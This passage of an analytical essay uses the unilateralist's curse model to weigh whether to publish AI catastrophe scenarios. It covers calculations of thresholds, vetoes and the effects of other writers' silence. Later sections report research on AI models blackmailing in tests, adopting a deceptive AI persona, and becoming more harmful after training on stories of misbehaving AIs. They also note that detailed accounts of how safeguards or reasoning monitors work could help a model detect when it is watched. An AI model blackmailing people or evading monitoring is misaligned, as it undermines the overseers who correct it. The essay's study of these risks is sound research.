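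A bias shared by the whole community is another problem. The shared error in the calculation above is as likely to be too low as too high, so it evens out over many decisions, but a bias is always in the same direction. People who have devoted their careers to warning about AI might overrate the benefit of almost any warning. Suppose they all overestimate the value of a scenario by 1, on top of their individual errors, and a particular scenario is really worth −0.5. Each of them would judge it favourably about 69 per cent of the time, and a majority vote among five would approve it 83 per cent of the time. A larger vote would be wrong even more often, because Condorcet's theorem works in reverse when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

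Bostrom and colleagues call the extra risk from shared optimism "unrelated to the curse". Raising the threshold by the amount calculated from the model won't remove this risk, because that amount corrects only for selecting the highest of several unbiased estimates. More opinions from the same community won't help either, so people who don't share the bias have to point it out.

The bias might equally run the other way. A community that often discusses information hazards could start to see them in harmless stories. Nobody seems to have measured which tendency is stronger among scenario writers, so it would be rash to assume that their errors average out to zero or that they lean in a particular direction.

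### The others stayed silent because they expected harm

This assumption does most of the work when a writer reasons from other people's silence, and it is probably the weakest of all for scenarios. In the 2021 thread, the researcher Neel Nanda asked why people had written so little about concrete ways AI could lead to an existential catastrophe. Christiano, who had published several such stories himself, replied that he wasn't sure and offered some guesses:

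- Anything concrete is almost certainly wrong, so people prefer vaguer accounts.
- It isn't clear what a story is for, and most people have other plans for doing good that excite them more.
- Someone with the right background will soon spot an error, which is demoralising, and some readers may take the error to undermine the author's wider view.
- Writing a good story is hard and slow.
- Many of those most interested in the future expect AI to take off very fast, and may feel that there is little left to say about it.

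None of the listed reasons is that a scenario would be dangerous. Some reflect doubt that a scenario would achieve much, and the worry about errors concerns harm only to the credibility of the author's position. A person can think a scenario isn't worth months of work without judging that a finished one would make the world worse. Someone who already has a draft has done that work, so other people's reluctance to start is almost no evidence about whether to publish it.

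Christiano was guessing at why detailed scenarios were rare, and they have become less rare since. By 2025 several people had found the time to write them and had shown that others would read them. Someone who keeps a similar story private today is therefore less likely to be doing so because they see no point in publishing it. Even so, his list shows that innocent reasons for silence are common.

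The earlier case of three people whose impressions are each right 75 per cent of the time, which uses the model from *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, can show how much this weakens the inference. In that case, the others' silence reflected unfavourable impressions and cut the chance that publication is good from 75 to 25 per cent. Now suppose each of the others had only some chance of having considered publication. Anyone who considered it would have published on a favourable impression, while anyone who didn't would have stayed silent regardless.

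| Chance that each of the two others had considered publishing | Chance that publication is good, given their silence |
|---|---|
| 0% | 75% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 100% | 25% |

The others' silence makes publishing the worse choice only if each of them was at least 70 per cent likely to have considered it. That is a reasonable guess if both have told the writer that they drafted the same idea and dropped it, but a strong assumption about two acquaintances who work on something else.

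Weak evidence from each silent person can still add up. If each had only a 20 per cent chance of having considered publication, ten of them would bring the probability that publication is good just below half. Ten is not many for an idea that is fairly obvious to specialists. The calculation assumes that their impressions are independent, which the previous section gives reason to doubt, so the real number would be higher.

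People who stay silent may also know about the curse and be correcting for it. Someone who has raised their threshold for publishing will stay silent even when their estimate is mildly favourable, so their silence is weaker evidence of harm than the silence of someone who would publish on any favourable estimate. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites research on American federal auctions in which firms dealt with the winner's curse impressively well. Firms that bid repeatedly can see what past mistakes cost them. Scenario writers rarely get such feedback, but those who frequent forums where people discuss the curse could easily have adjusted for it already.

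By default, then, other people's silence is weak evidence against publishing a scenario. It deserves real weight when the writer has some reason to think that they had the idea, could have published it and thought about the consequences.

### Nobody can take the step back

Bostrom and colleagues give one example in which acting alone clearly turned out badly. In the mid-nineteenth century, Australia had almost no wild rabbits, although plenty of people could have introduced them. In 1859 Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two from England, expecting them to do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

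Unlike rabbits, a text spreads only if people or their software copy it. An author may be able to withdraw a scenario in time if hardly anyone has noticed it, but can't withdraw a popular one, because readers will have quoted, saved and summarised it. Web archives also keep pages after their owners have changed or removed them. The Internet Archive, for example, holds a copy of the 2013 working paper on the curse. A scenario is therefore hardest to withdraw when it has reached many people and its effects are largest.

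Besides deleting a text, an author can publish a correction, which may help a good deal if a forecast was mistaken. If a date turns out wrong, the author can explain why, and critics will probably point out the error first. But many people who read the original will never see the correction, and those who do may remember the story better. Officials who have begun to spend money because of a forecast may find it hard to stop. A correction also comes too late for an AI model that has already been trained on the original text. And it can't help if the text describes a workable method of attack, since there is no error to correct.

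Bostrom and colleagues say that the curse also applies, in a milder form, to actions that can be undone. Undoing them would waste resources, the damage might occur before anyone noticed, and people who disagreed might keep reversing one another's work. In publishing, such reversals would take the form of a long exchange of scenarios and rebuttals, which takes a lot of time and effort but may also teach people something.

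*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* contains a way to allow for the difference. It treats publishing harmful material and withholding good material as mistakes that can be unequally bad. If they are equally bad, a person should publish when the chance that publication is good exceeds 50 per cent. If later correction makes wrongful publication half as bad as wrongful silence, the threshold falls to 33 per cent. If permanence makes it twice as bad, the threshold rises to 67 per cent. In the three-person case above, someone who thinks the other two were each 50 per cent likely to have considered publishing has a 60 per cent chance of doing good by publishing. They should publish a forecast that they can correct, but withhold an idea if wrongly releasing it would be twice as bad as wrongly withholding it.

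### Building AI and writing about it

Scenario writing meets the conditions only in part, so it matters whether the curse does serious damage in this area. Armstrong addresses that question in general terms in his 2016 reply to Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, pointing out that many institutions already cope with individual misjudgement. A researcher whose software finds a promising malaria drug should almost certainly pass it on, even if the software also flags possible side effects, because later testing is meant to find them. Entrepreneurs pursue ideas that most people think worthless, and society benefits from the few that work. Courts, politics, markets and academia all let people press their own case while others challenge it.

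Armstrong says the curse matters most where society has no such protection. He names tail risks (small chances of extreme harm), poorly regulated areas and new technologies. He says future AI falls into all three categories, and he explicitly excludes the AI of 2016. Most of his examples involve making or releasing something, such as leaded petrol in the 1920s or a product that a large technology company releases to a huge number of people at once.

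Armstrong's closest example to publishing is gain-of-function research on flu viruses, in which scientists give a virus new abilities in order to study them. Besides the danger of a laboratory escape, he mentions that terrorists or government weapons programmes might use the experimental protocols. When challenged, the researchers tended to rely on internal reviews, reviewers with similar priorities and general arguments for the pursuit of knowledge. He sees no reason to think that these normal safeguards of science suit a small chance of an enormous disaster.

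He adds that people have little data on such disasters and must rely on theoretical models, so their views differ widely and "the curse bites harder". The 2016 model supports this. It measures harm in units of a typical error, so if errors double, an initiative at −2 moves to −1, and the chance that at least one of five people wrongly carries it out rises from 11 to 58 per cent. Estimates of how a scenario will affect politics or future AI systems are surely among the less certain ones.

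A scenario that reveals a workable route to mass death is much like a flu protocol, and Armstrong's reasoning applies to it. A scenario that makes a doubtful forecast is more like an entrepreneur's idea. No regulator approves either, but public argument is a partial safeguard because it can expose a bad forecast. Public argument can't stop a working method from working, and experts who debate the method in public may confirm to a malicious reader that it is worth trying. The effect of stories on AI models falls in between. Fiction has a long history, but training AI on it is new, and rebuttals from human critics don't obviously protect a model that has learned from the story.

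Christiano is less worried about AI than about biosecurity, where he sympathises with people who are extremely careful because he thinks it seems easier to make things worse than better. When people raise similar fears about work on AI, policy or "gathering better knowledge about the world", he often thinks the side effects they predict are unlikely to matter much compared with the benefits. He thinks changing the world a lot usually takes a lot of deliberate effort. Daniel Filan replied in the same thread that well-meaning people might try to build AI, with a serious chance of very bad results, so people doing related work had reason to watch for harm.

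If Christiano is right about the size of the side effects, a mistaken publication is very likely but does little harm. With five people and a shared idea worth −0.1, someone wrongly publishes about 95 per cent of the time, but the average loss is less than 0.1. The average loss is 0.58 for an idea worth −1 and about 0.2 for one worth −2. The curse does the most harm with ideas in the middle of that range, which are harmful enough to matter and ambiguous enough that a sensible person could think them worth publishing.

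## Does the model argue for restraint?

When several people have the same moderately harmful idea, the unilateralist's curse seems to give each of them a reason to hold back. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, says people bring up the curse especially when they want to stop someone else from doing something risky. Nobody appears to have used it publicly against *AI 2027* or a similar scenario, so the argument below is a reconstruction based on the principle of conformity that Bostrom and colleagues proposed.

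### From many possible publishers to a higher bar

1. Several people could each disclose the idea behind a scenario, and once one of them does, it is out.
2. None of them knows whether disclosure would do more good than harm. Each has an estimate, which may be too high or too low.
3. If each publishes whenever their own estimate is favourable, the most favourable estimate decides for everyone, and harmful ideas come out too often.
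4. A writer who cares about the common good should follow the rule that would serve it best if everyone in the same position followed it.
5. The best such rule is to publish only when one's estimate exceeds a certain level, which is higher than the level that would suit someone deciding alone.
6. So the writer should publish only if their estimate exceeds that raised threshold.

How far this applies to a given scenario depends on the conditions in the previous section, above all on whether anyone else has the unpublished idea. The argument for restraint also assumes that a writer should follow a rule because it would work well if everyone followed it, even though not everyone will. That moral premise is open to question.

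Bostrom and colleagues don't tie the rule to one moral theory. Rule consequentialists can treat it as a moral principle, because they think the right rules are those whose general acceptance would have the best results. People with other views can treat it as a guide to judging more accurately what serves the common good. Armstrong's proof supports this use, since it shows that nobody gains by departing from the best shared threshold while the others follow it.

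The model supports a higher threshold for publication, which many scenarios would meet. If five writers each publish only when they estimate a scenario's value to be above 1, a scenario worth +1 still has a 96.9 per cent chance of being published.

The right threshold for publishing depends on the average value of such scenarios. The threshold of about 1 for four people assumes that initiatives are as likely to be harmful as beneficial. If most scenarios do good, an unfavourable impression of one is more likely to be mistaken, so the threshold should be lower. The following figures change only the paper's assumption about the average value.

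| Average true value of such scenarios | Share that do good | Best threshold for a lone writer | Best threshold for each of four writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 1.00 |
| +0.5 | 69% | −0.5 | 0.77 |
| +1 | 84% | −1 | 0.56 |

A lone writer who knows that 84 per cent of scenarios do good should publish even if their own looks mildly harmful, because their impression is weaker evidence than the general record. Each of four such writers still needs a favourable estimate before publishing, because the other three's silence is evidence against it. With four writers, the estimate each needs doesn't fall to zero until the average value of scenarios reaches about +2.5, when more than 99 per cent of them do good.

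### Others will publish anyway

A writer may feel that holding back is pointless because someone less scrupulous will publish the idea. Suppose five writers have the same idea. Some publish on any favourable estimate, while the rest publish only if their estimate is above 1, which is slightly below the best threshold for five writers.

| Writers who ignore the threshold | Chance that someone publishes an idea worth −1 | Chance that someone publishes an idea worth +0.5 |
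|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.9% | 84.2% |
| 1 | 23.3% | 92.9% |
| 2 | 33.9% | 96.9% |
| 3 | 43.1% | 98.6% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 99.4% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 99.7% |

If all but one person show restraint, the chance of wrongful publication is 23.3 per cent. That is more than double the 10.9 per cent when everyone does, but less than half the 57.8 per cent when nobody does. Partial compliance therefore reduces the risk considerably, even though any one person can still defeat it in a particular case by publishing.

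A single careful writer among four careless ones achieves less, lowering the chance of wrongful publication from 57.8 to 51.0 per cent. But the idea worth +0.5 still comes out 99.4 per cent of the time, down from 99.7, because one of the others will nearly always publish it. A writer who is confident that other people will publish whatever is worth publishing therefore has less reason to fear withholding something good.

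Silence from careless colleagues is also stronger evidence against publishing than silence from careful ones, which is why the fourth person's threshold rose to about 2.5 in the earlier example. Expecting others to be reckless is therefore a reason to set a higher threshold if they have considered the idea and not yet published it.

The objection succeeds if someone else is certain to publish the idea. The writer's choice then doesn't affect whether the idea gets out, though it may affect when that happens and how much attention the idea gets.

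Publishing a careful account of an idea may also be justified if somebody else would otherwise publish a more dangerous one. Suppose a careless account does harm of 1, a careful account does harm of 0.5, and whichever appears first leaves no audience for the other. If four other writers would each publish the careless account whenever they estimated its net benefit to be above zero, there is a 49.9 per cent chance that at least one of them will. Waiting then does about 0.5 harm on average, the same as publishing the careful account now. If the four would publish only when their estimate exceeded 1, the chance drops to 8.8 per cent and waiting is much better. Publishing first therefore makes sense only when other writers show little restraint, which they will if everyone reasons this way.

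### One more story changes little

Shortly after *AI 2027* came out, Saffron Huang, who works on the societal impacts of AI, posted that trying to predict AI outcomes accurately was "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted* quotes her post and interviews her about it. She objects that the authors' credentials and smooth narrative make the events seem inevitable, and that the text gives readers little idea of how they could change them. A friend of hers who works in AI safety found *AI 2027* depressing.

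Huang also describes how a prediction can help bring about what it predicts. Venture capitalists fund a technology because of the hype around it, and the technology then wins the market because of the funding. Her interviewer adds a parallel from the early Cold War. A government that expects its adversary to escalate will interpret whatever the adversary does as escalation, and its response may provoke actual escalation.

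*AI 2027* anticipates part of this charge. In a footnote about people who present a prediction in the hope of making it come true, it states, "We emphatically are not doing this" (quoted in a comment on *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*). But the footnote is about the team's motives, and Huang is worried about the effects.

By Huang's account, Kokotajlo replied to her that the team didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy but didn't expect to have that much influence. He said a positive vision and policy recommendations would follow, and would make more sense once people understood where things were heading by default. He also preferred a broad public conversation to having a handful of powerful people exert influence behind the scenes. Huang thought he probably underrated his influence, and asked why the team hadn't waited to release everything together.

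A scenario that hardly affects its readers does little harm but also little good, so having little influence doesn't by itself answer the worry. If we divide an initiative's true value and the errors in judging it by ten, the chance of a wrong decision stays the same. The decision matters a tenth as much, so a writer should spend less time on it, but the lower stakes don't make a weak case for publishing any stronger. It would also be odd to publish a story hoping to start a national conversation while assuming that it is too minor to mislead one.

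Huang's suggestion to wait fits the idea of a raised bar well. A scenario released with recommendations is a different initiative from the scenario alone and could have a higher value. Kokotajlo had a reason for releasing them separately, so the two disagreed in their estimates of value, as people in the model do.

The team has answered at greater length another version of the charge, that stories about evil AI might make real systems behave badly. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, a 2025 post, distinguishes two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict vast amounts of text. In post-training, developers reward some responses over others, for instance to teach the model to be helpful or to solve coding problems.

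AI Futures Project thinks post-training has much more influence on how a model behaves. Claude 4, for example, mostly behaved like the assistant Anthropic had trained it to be rather than a robot from a film. The team also expects post-training to take up a growing share of computing power. It discusses an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained Claude on invented documents saying Claude constantly cheats at tasks. This made the model more likely to cheat, but even simple post-training aimed at its behaviour removed most of the effect.

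The post also argues that anything the team writes is "a drop in the ocean". There are already thousands of stories about good and bad AIs, so one more should do very little harm by this route, while it might do a lot of good by getting people to think about the future. This is a better argument than saying that the scenario will have little influence on people, which would reduce the benefit too. The harm depends on the story's share of the training text, which can be tiny even if the story influences many readers. If the claim is right, it raises the true value of publishing.

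Experiments leave the size of the effect very uncertain. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch and had them choose between a safe and a harmful action in thousands of imagined situations, some based on *AI 2027*. Adding text about misbehaving AIs, until it made up about 1 per cent of the training data, raised the rate of harmful choices from 45 to 51 per cent. The rate stayed at 40 per cent on questions with no matching documents, and after post-training the model with the extra text made fewer harmful choices than the ordinary one. Filtering out most text about AI lowered the original 45 per cent rate to 31 per cent, while adding text about well-behaved AIs lowered it to 9 per cent. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports a stronger effect from very few texts. Researchers further trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories, 100 of which showed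 a helpful person giving harmful advice after an insult. The model then gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations with a rude user, compared with 0.9 per cent when all the stories were harmless. But this was concentrated training on an existing model, whereas a published story would be a tiny part of a huge collection of web pages. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude's blackmail came largely from pretraining and that post-training had failed to discourage it. They also found that training on documents about Claude's principles and stories of admirable AIs could cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

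The amounts of text involved support the "drop in the ocean" argument. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to get a rise of six percentage points. A 50,000-token scenario would be less than a hundred-thousandth of that amount of text.

The claim that post-training dominates looks weaker than it did in 2025. A reader replied to AI Futures Project that a model might fall back on characters from its pre-training data when a situation was unlike anything in its post-training. Finn (2026), in *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, quotes a similar explanation from Anthropic, that in such cases Claude "reverts to prior expectations from pre-training data". Post-training can fix the problem once developers know about it. Kutasov and colleagues report that since Claude Haiku 4.5, no Claude model has resorted to blackmail in the test that first revealed the behaviour.

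Some texts may also have more influence than their length suggests. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes how Claude 4, during training, sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's own research. Anthropic thought the model had probably learned it from published transcripts, and had to take further measures to remove it. AI Futures Project concedes in a footnote that if its scenario proves "eerily accurate", a future AI might identify with the AI in that story instead of a famous film robot. The team doesn't expect to be that accurate, but it is aiming for accuracy, so the scenario's benefits and this risk would grow together.

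If the effect turns out to be serious, AI Futures Project thinks companies should clean their training data, because nobody could get the whole world to stop discussing misaligned AI. Existing films, novels and research papers would remain even if nobody published new scenarios. Companies can filter such texts out or label them as examples of bad behaviour, so the effect on AI models is a poor reason not to publish a general scenario. The curse also hardly applies to this effect, since each story adds a small amount to the training data whatever other people publish.

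The argument that a scenario is only one story among thousands does not justify including a detailed account of how an AI could evade a particular safeguard. Anyone who knows of such a weakness can disclose it, and a single disclosure may be enough to cause harm. Tice and colleagues single out detailed discussion of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help the model infer when someone is watching.

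### Unilateral action has often done good

Bostrom and colleagues raise a historical objection to their own principle. If we "backtest" it by imagining that people in the past had followed it, it isn't clear that the world would have been better off. Mavericks and dissidents began much of what people now regard as progress, often by doing things that most of their contemporaries would have opposed.

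The paper's main example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study showing how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of his peers with security clearance presumably didn't think that leaking the study would serve the common good. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among the people in a position to leak it, he would apparently have had to conclude that he shouldn't.

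*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds other examples, including Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to disinfect their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom. It argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform, from group loyalty and the fear of losing funding to imprisonment and worse, and that a general principle of conformity would add to this pressure and slow progress. The essay accepts the need for caution about weapons technology, but recommends arguing about the specific harm instead of appealing to a vague rule.

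Some of these examples don't fit the model. Tubman and the slaveholders were not making different estimates of a shared good. A commenter on the essay makes a similar point about Ellsberg. Many of the people who kept the study secret had taken part in what it revealed, so their silence was weak evidence that a leak would do harm. Semmelweis is a better example, because his colleagues presumably also wanted their patients to live. But a hospital can try hand-washing on one ward and stop if it doesn't help, whereas nobody can disclose a dangerous method on a trial basis.

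Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember unilateral acts better when they turned out well, perhaps because the successes were rarer but more extreme. A fair test would need a list of such acts chosen without regard to their outcomes, and neither the paper nor the essay provides one. Bostrom and colleagues also question who should have a say in Ellsberg's case. A wider vote that included outsiders might have favoured the leak. The same argument could support a scenario writer whose colleagues want to keep quiet about a danger that readers would have to live with.

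Bostrom and colleagues mainly answer that other pressures may have offset the curse. If scholars in past centuries were far too deferential to authority, the curse could have brought the amount of independent action closer to what was best. It could therefore have done good on balance in the past and still be a bias that people should correct when those pressures are weak. They claim only a prima facie case for the principle, meaning one that other considerations can outweigh.

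Suppose that fear of ridicule makes each of five writers value every scenario at 1 less than they think it is worth. They already behave as if they had a threshold of 1, though they may never have heard of the curse. If they then read about it and raise their threshold by another 1, the chance that a scenario worth +1 is published falls from 96.9 per cent to 57.8 per cent. The chance that one worth −1 is wrongly published falls from 10.9 per cent to 0.7 per cent, but it was already fairly low.

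The historical objection can therefore lower the bar for publishing, and strong enough pressure to conform can remove the need for any adjustment. Scenario writers face some of this pressure, as Kokotajlo seems to have done in 2021. But they also have more encouragement now than they did then, including a large audience and prizes. Each writer probably has to judge their own case by asking whether they would be embarrassed to publish or disappointed not to.

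Commenters on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* also disagree about whether the past is a good guide. One says that technology has entered a new phase, in which independent action may be good "until it suddenly isn't", and another replies that every age could have made the same claim. A third points out that writing has no effect without a willing audience, and that popular texts often express what people already feel. This is a good reason to worry less about scenarios that work by persuasion, because many readers have to agree before anything happens, but it is little reason to worry less about a method of attack, which needs only one willing reader.

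The essay's advice to argue about specific harms is sensible, but it doesn't remove the curse. An author who has studied those harms may still have the wrong estimate, and if five authors study them separately, the most favourable of their five estimates still decides whether the scenario is published. Careful study does make the errors smaller, and if such scenarios are as likely to do good as harm, the threshold for publishing falls roughly in proportion to the errors.

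### A habit of holding back

People who learn about the curse may oversimplify it into a rule against any independent act whose value others might dispute. If everyone in a group followed this rule, the group would do too little. Almost any scenario worth publishing is open to dispute, because it makes claims about an uncertain future and often criticises powerful organisations.

In the earlier calculation, four people who published on any favourable estimate still gained 0.23 per initiative on average, whereas four who never published would gain nothing. The cruder rule of never publishing is therefore worse than making no correction at all. It would be better only if the average scenario were worth less than about −0.43, which would mean that at least two-thirds of scenarios were harmful. Even then, a suitable threshold would do at least as well as never publishing, because people would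 still publish the few scenarios that looked exceptionally good.

A group can also lose information by holding back. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on why agreement among forecasters who usually differ is especially strong evidence. Getting such evidence requires people who develop their own views and are willing to consider that the group is wrong. The commenter proposes that people think independently but take important actions together.

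Waiting for general agreement works well for releasing a modified organism, because scientists can argue for years before anyone acts. It is harder to apply to writing, since publishing is how most people share an independent view. If everyone with an unusual forecast waits, readers will see only forecasts that people already accept, and the apparent agreement will be weaker evidence. The bar for publishing a new estimate of when AI might automate research should therefore be low. This reason doesn't apply to an unpublished way to disable a hospital network, because people can think independently about AI without knowing it.

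This objection defeats the cruder rule but not the argument for a raised threshold. It also gives writers a reason to check whether the threshold is working as intended. A writer who has applied it to ten drafts and published none has probably set it too high, unless the drafts were unusually dangerous.

### Facts that would decide

None of these objections removes the need for a higher threshold for publishing when several people hold a dangerous idea that hasn't yet been disclosed, unless someone else is certain to publish it or writers are already holding back enough. How high the threshold should be depends largely on facts that nobody has yet collected.

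To estimate how often scenarios have done good, researchers could interview officials and AI developers who read *AI 2027* and ask what they did differently as a result. People aren't always right about what influenced them, but a few dated memos or changed budgets would be better evidence than the impressions people now rely on. The bar for publishing similar scenarios should fall if most readers became more careful, and rise if many concluded that they needed to race.

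Another unknown is how many people have had the same ideas and dropped them. An anonymous survey could ask authors, in general terms, what they left out and why, without asking them to reveal the ideas. The answers would show how much weight a writer should give to other people's silence. They could also show how many had kept quiet out of embarrassment, which would help measure the pressure to conform.

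The effect on AI models is easier to test. Researchers could add one copy of a realistic scenario to one model's training data and many copies to another's, then compare the models after thorough post-training. Tice and colleagues have released their models and data, so others could build on their work. In Transformer, Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who studies the problem, calls it "pretty hypothetical" but thinks the mechanism is probably real. He notes that many kinds of bad behaviour in models today closely resemble what people had predicted online. The predictions may have been right, researchers may be finding only what they expect, or the predictions may have helped cause the behaviour. A writer who knew which of these was true could estimate the value of a new scenario with much less error.

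## How the same model counts against withholding

Bostrom and colleagues define the unilateralist's curse broadly enough to cover spoiling, where one member of a group blocks an initiative alone. If any member can block, the member with the lowest estimate of an initiative's value decides for everyone, and the group loses too many good initiatives.

One of their examples comes from Norse mythology. Hel, the goddess of the underworld, promised to release the god Baldr if everything in the world, alive or dead, shed a tear for him. Everything did except the giantess Þökk, so Baldr had to stay. Other cases include a committee that can't meet unless all its members attend, and a treaty that takes effect only when every signatory has ratified it.

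Another example is the United Nations Security Council, where China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto any resolution that isn't procedural. In the Council's early years the Soviet Union often used its veto to keep new members out of the UN. More recently, the United States has vetoed resolutions criticising Israel, and Russia and China have vetoed resolutions on the conflict in Syria. National interest presumably explains some of these vetoes, and the model doesn't cover those. But governments also defend vetoes by appealing to the common good. In 2011 the United States argued that a resolution condemning Israeli settlements would get in the way of peace talks. If American officials believed this and were wrong, their veto was the kind of spoiling the model describes.

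Bostrom and colleagues call spoiling "formally equivalent" to the original curse, "with merely the sign reversed". When each member of a group has a veto, one member who underestimates the value of a good action can stop it. The model's errors follow a symmetrical bell curve, so an underestimate is as likely as an overestimate of the same size.

### What a veto buys and what it costs

Suppose five reviewers can each veto a scenario worth +1. Each reviewer blocks it if their estimate of its value falls below zero, which happens 15.9 per cent of the time. All five approve it only 42.2 per cent of the time (0.841 to the fifth power), so the panel blocks it 57.8 per cent of the time. Five people who could each publish alone had the same chance of releasing a scenario worth −1. However, the panel almost never approves a scenario worth −1, because all five reviewers would have to wrongly estimate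 its value to be above zero.

| Reviewers with a veto | Chance that they block a scenario worth +1 | Chance that they pass a scenario worth −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 29.2% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 40.4% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 0.01% |

Most of the protection comes from the first two reviewers. If good and harmful scenarios are equally common, adding a third reviewer makes sense only if wrongly releasing a scenario is more than about five times as bad as wrongly withholding one. For a fifth reviewer to make sense, a wrongful release would have to be about 150 times as bad.

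Economists studied much the same trade-off long before anyone named the curse. In *Human fallibility and economic organization* (1985), Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared two ways for an organisation to choose projects. In a "polyarchy", a project that one reviewer rejects goes to another, who can still accept it. In a hierarchy, both reviewers must approve. If each reviewer accepts a good project with probability p, the polyarchy accepts it with probability p(2 − p) and the hierarchy with probability p². The same formulas apply to bad projects, with a lower p. A hierarchy therefore accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy but also rejects more good ones. Which does better depends on how many of the projects are good and how much is at stake in each.

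The same is true of scenarios. The figures below are the average gain per scenario for a group of five, with true values spread as widely as in the 2016 paper. The last column gives the average gain with no judgement at all.

| Average true value of scenarios | Any of five can publish | Any of five can block | Everything appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.06 | 0.09 | −0.50 |
| 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |
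| +0.5 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

If scenarios are as likely to do good as harm, a panel with vetoes does exactly as well as five people who can each publish alone. Both do worse than letting one ordinary person decide for everyone, which would gain 0.28. If the average scenario is worth +0.5, the panel does worse than no review at all. The two break even at an average of about +0.36, where 64 per cent of scenarios do good. Anyone who wants to give several people a veto over AI catastrophe scenarios is therefore assuming that a good many of those scenarios are harmful.

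Reviewers can correct for the problem much as publishers can, by estimating the scenario's value as if they were the most pessimistic judge. Their thresholds are the negatives of those in the original model. With two reviewers, each should block only if their estimate is below −0.54, and with four, only if it is below about −1. If five reviewers lower their threshold from 0 to −1, the chance that at least one blocks a scenario worth +1 falls from 57.8 to 10.9 per cent, while the chance that all five pass a scenario worth −1 rises from 0.01 to 3.1 per cent.

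A conscientious reviewer may find this rule uncomfortable, because it means letting through a scenario they think is mildly harmful. It also relies on the other reviewers having read the draft properly. If they only skimmed it, their approval is weak evidence, as is the silence of a colleague who never considered publishing.

### The heckler's veto and the bureaucrat's curse

The LessWrong post *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse* (Davis, 2020) applies the idea of spoiling to online forums. Davis had seen people use the curse to justify censorship and suspected that some of them really wanted to protect an interest group's power. A member of a board of pre-readers who censors a post that the other pre-readers think fine is acting unilaterally, just like an author who publishes a post that other forum members think harmful.

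One reader replied that the original paper already made this point prominently, and that pre-readers could simply vote instead of each having a veto. Another objected to the title, because a "heckler's veto" usually means stopping a speaker by being loudly offended. A more substantial reply was that a veto's force depends on the alternatives. When one country vetoes a Security Council resolution, other countries can often act together anyway. An author whose post the pre-readers reject can also usually put it on a personal website. The pre-readers then control only access to the forum's audience, which matters a great deal for a story meant to persuade but very little for a dangerous technical detail.

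Davis also suggested that readers' votes on published posts might be an adequate check on the curse. If one member wrongly decides it is fine to publish someone's home address, the others will vote the post down until hardly anyone sees it. A commenter pointed out that voting teaches people what not to post next time but can't make an address private again. The commenter added that experts may recognise a danger other readers miss and then have to explain their objection, which can look much like heckling.

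Two years later the philosopher William MacAskill described the same problem in *EA and the current funding situation*, a post about effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. He called it the "bureaucrat's curse" and credited Nick Beckstead. If everyone can veto everyone else's actions and follows their own best guess, the most pessimistic person decides. A reader commented that this was a special case of the unilateralist's curse and quoted the 2016 paper's passage on spoiling.

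MacAskill's more useful observation is that a veto can be informal. He says that when someone asks for feedback on a plan and one person objects strongly, going ahead feels irresponsible even if it is right. A writer who shows a draft to four friends and drops it if anyone, including the writer, is unhappy with it has in effect given all five people a veto. None of the friends asked for that power, and some may have objected strongly only because they expected the writer to weigh their view against the others'.

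He also explains why informal vetoes tend to go unnoticed. People criticise organisations for their mistakes but rarely criticise anyone for failing to start one that should have existed. He mentions a talk on charitable giving he gave at MIT in 2012 and asks whether anyone would be berating him if he hadn't. Similarly, a reviewer may have to answer for approving a harmful scenario but will probably never hear again about a good one they blocked.

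His claim that effective altruists are generally too cautious is less well supported. He bases it on his own experience, and in the same post he says the movement was managing risks of harm "pretty well" and celebrates the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire whose exchange collapsed about six months later. The collapse had nothing to do with vetoes over publication, but it is a reason not to rely on an insider's impression of how careful a community is.

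### When a silent writer is a spoiler

A writer who keeps an AI catastrophe scenario private may seem to be vetoing it. That depends on whether anyone else can release it.

A writer who stays silent can't block an idea that four other people also have. If each of the four publishes whenever their own estimate is favourable, an idea worth +1 still comes out 99.9 per cent of the time. The group as a whole is still biased towards publication, so the writer has no reason to lower their threshold for publishing for fear of blocking a good idea.

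Someone who alone has an insight can keep it from others, at least until another person discovers it. But with only one judge there is no group bias, just the ordinary risk of misjudgement. The mirrored curse appears when the benefit depends on several people each sharing something only they know. Suppose five specialists each know a different step in a route to catastrophe, and officials will take the danger seriously only if they see the whole route. If the full account is worth +1 and each specialist contributes only if they estimate its value to be positive, at least one holds back 57.8 per cent of the time, and in those cases the officials don't see the whole route.

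A co-author whose consent the others need is a clearer case. Two authors who must both agree will wrongly withhold a scenario worth +1 in 29.2 per cent of cases, nearly twice as often as one author working alone. A co-author's veto is weaker if the others can publish without that person's contribution. They can cut a chapter the co-author wrote and publish the rest, but they probably can't do the same with a central idea the co-author supplied in confidence.

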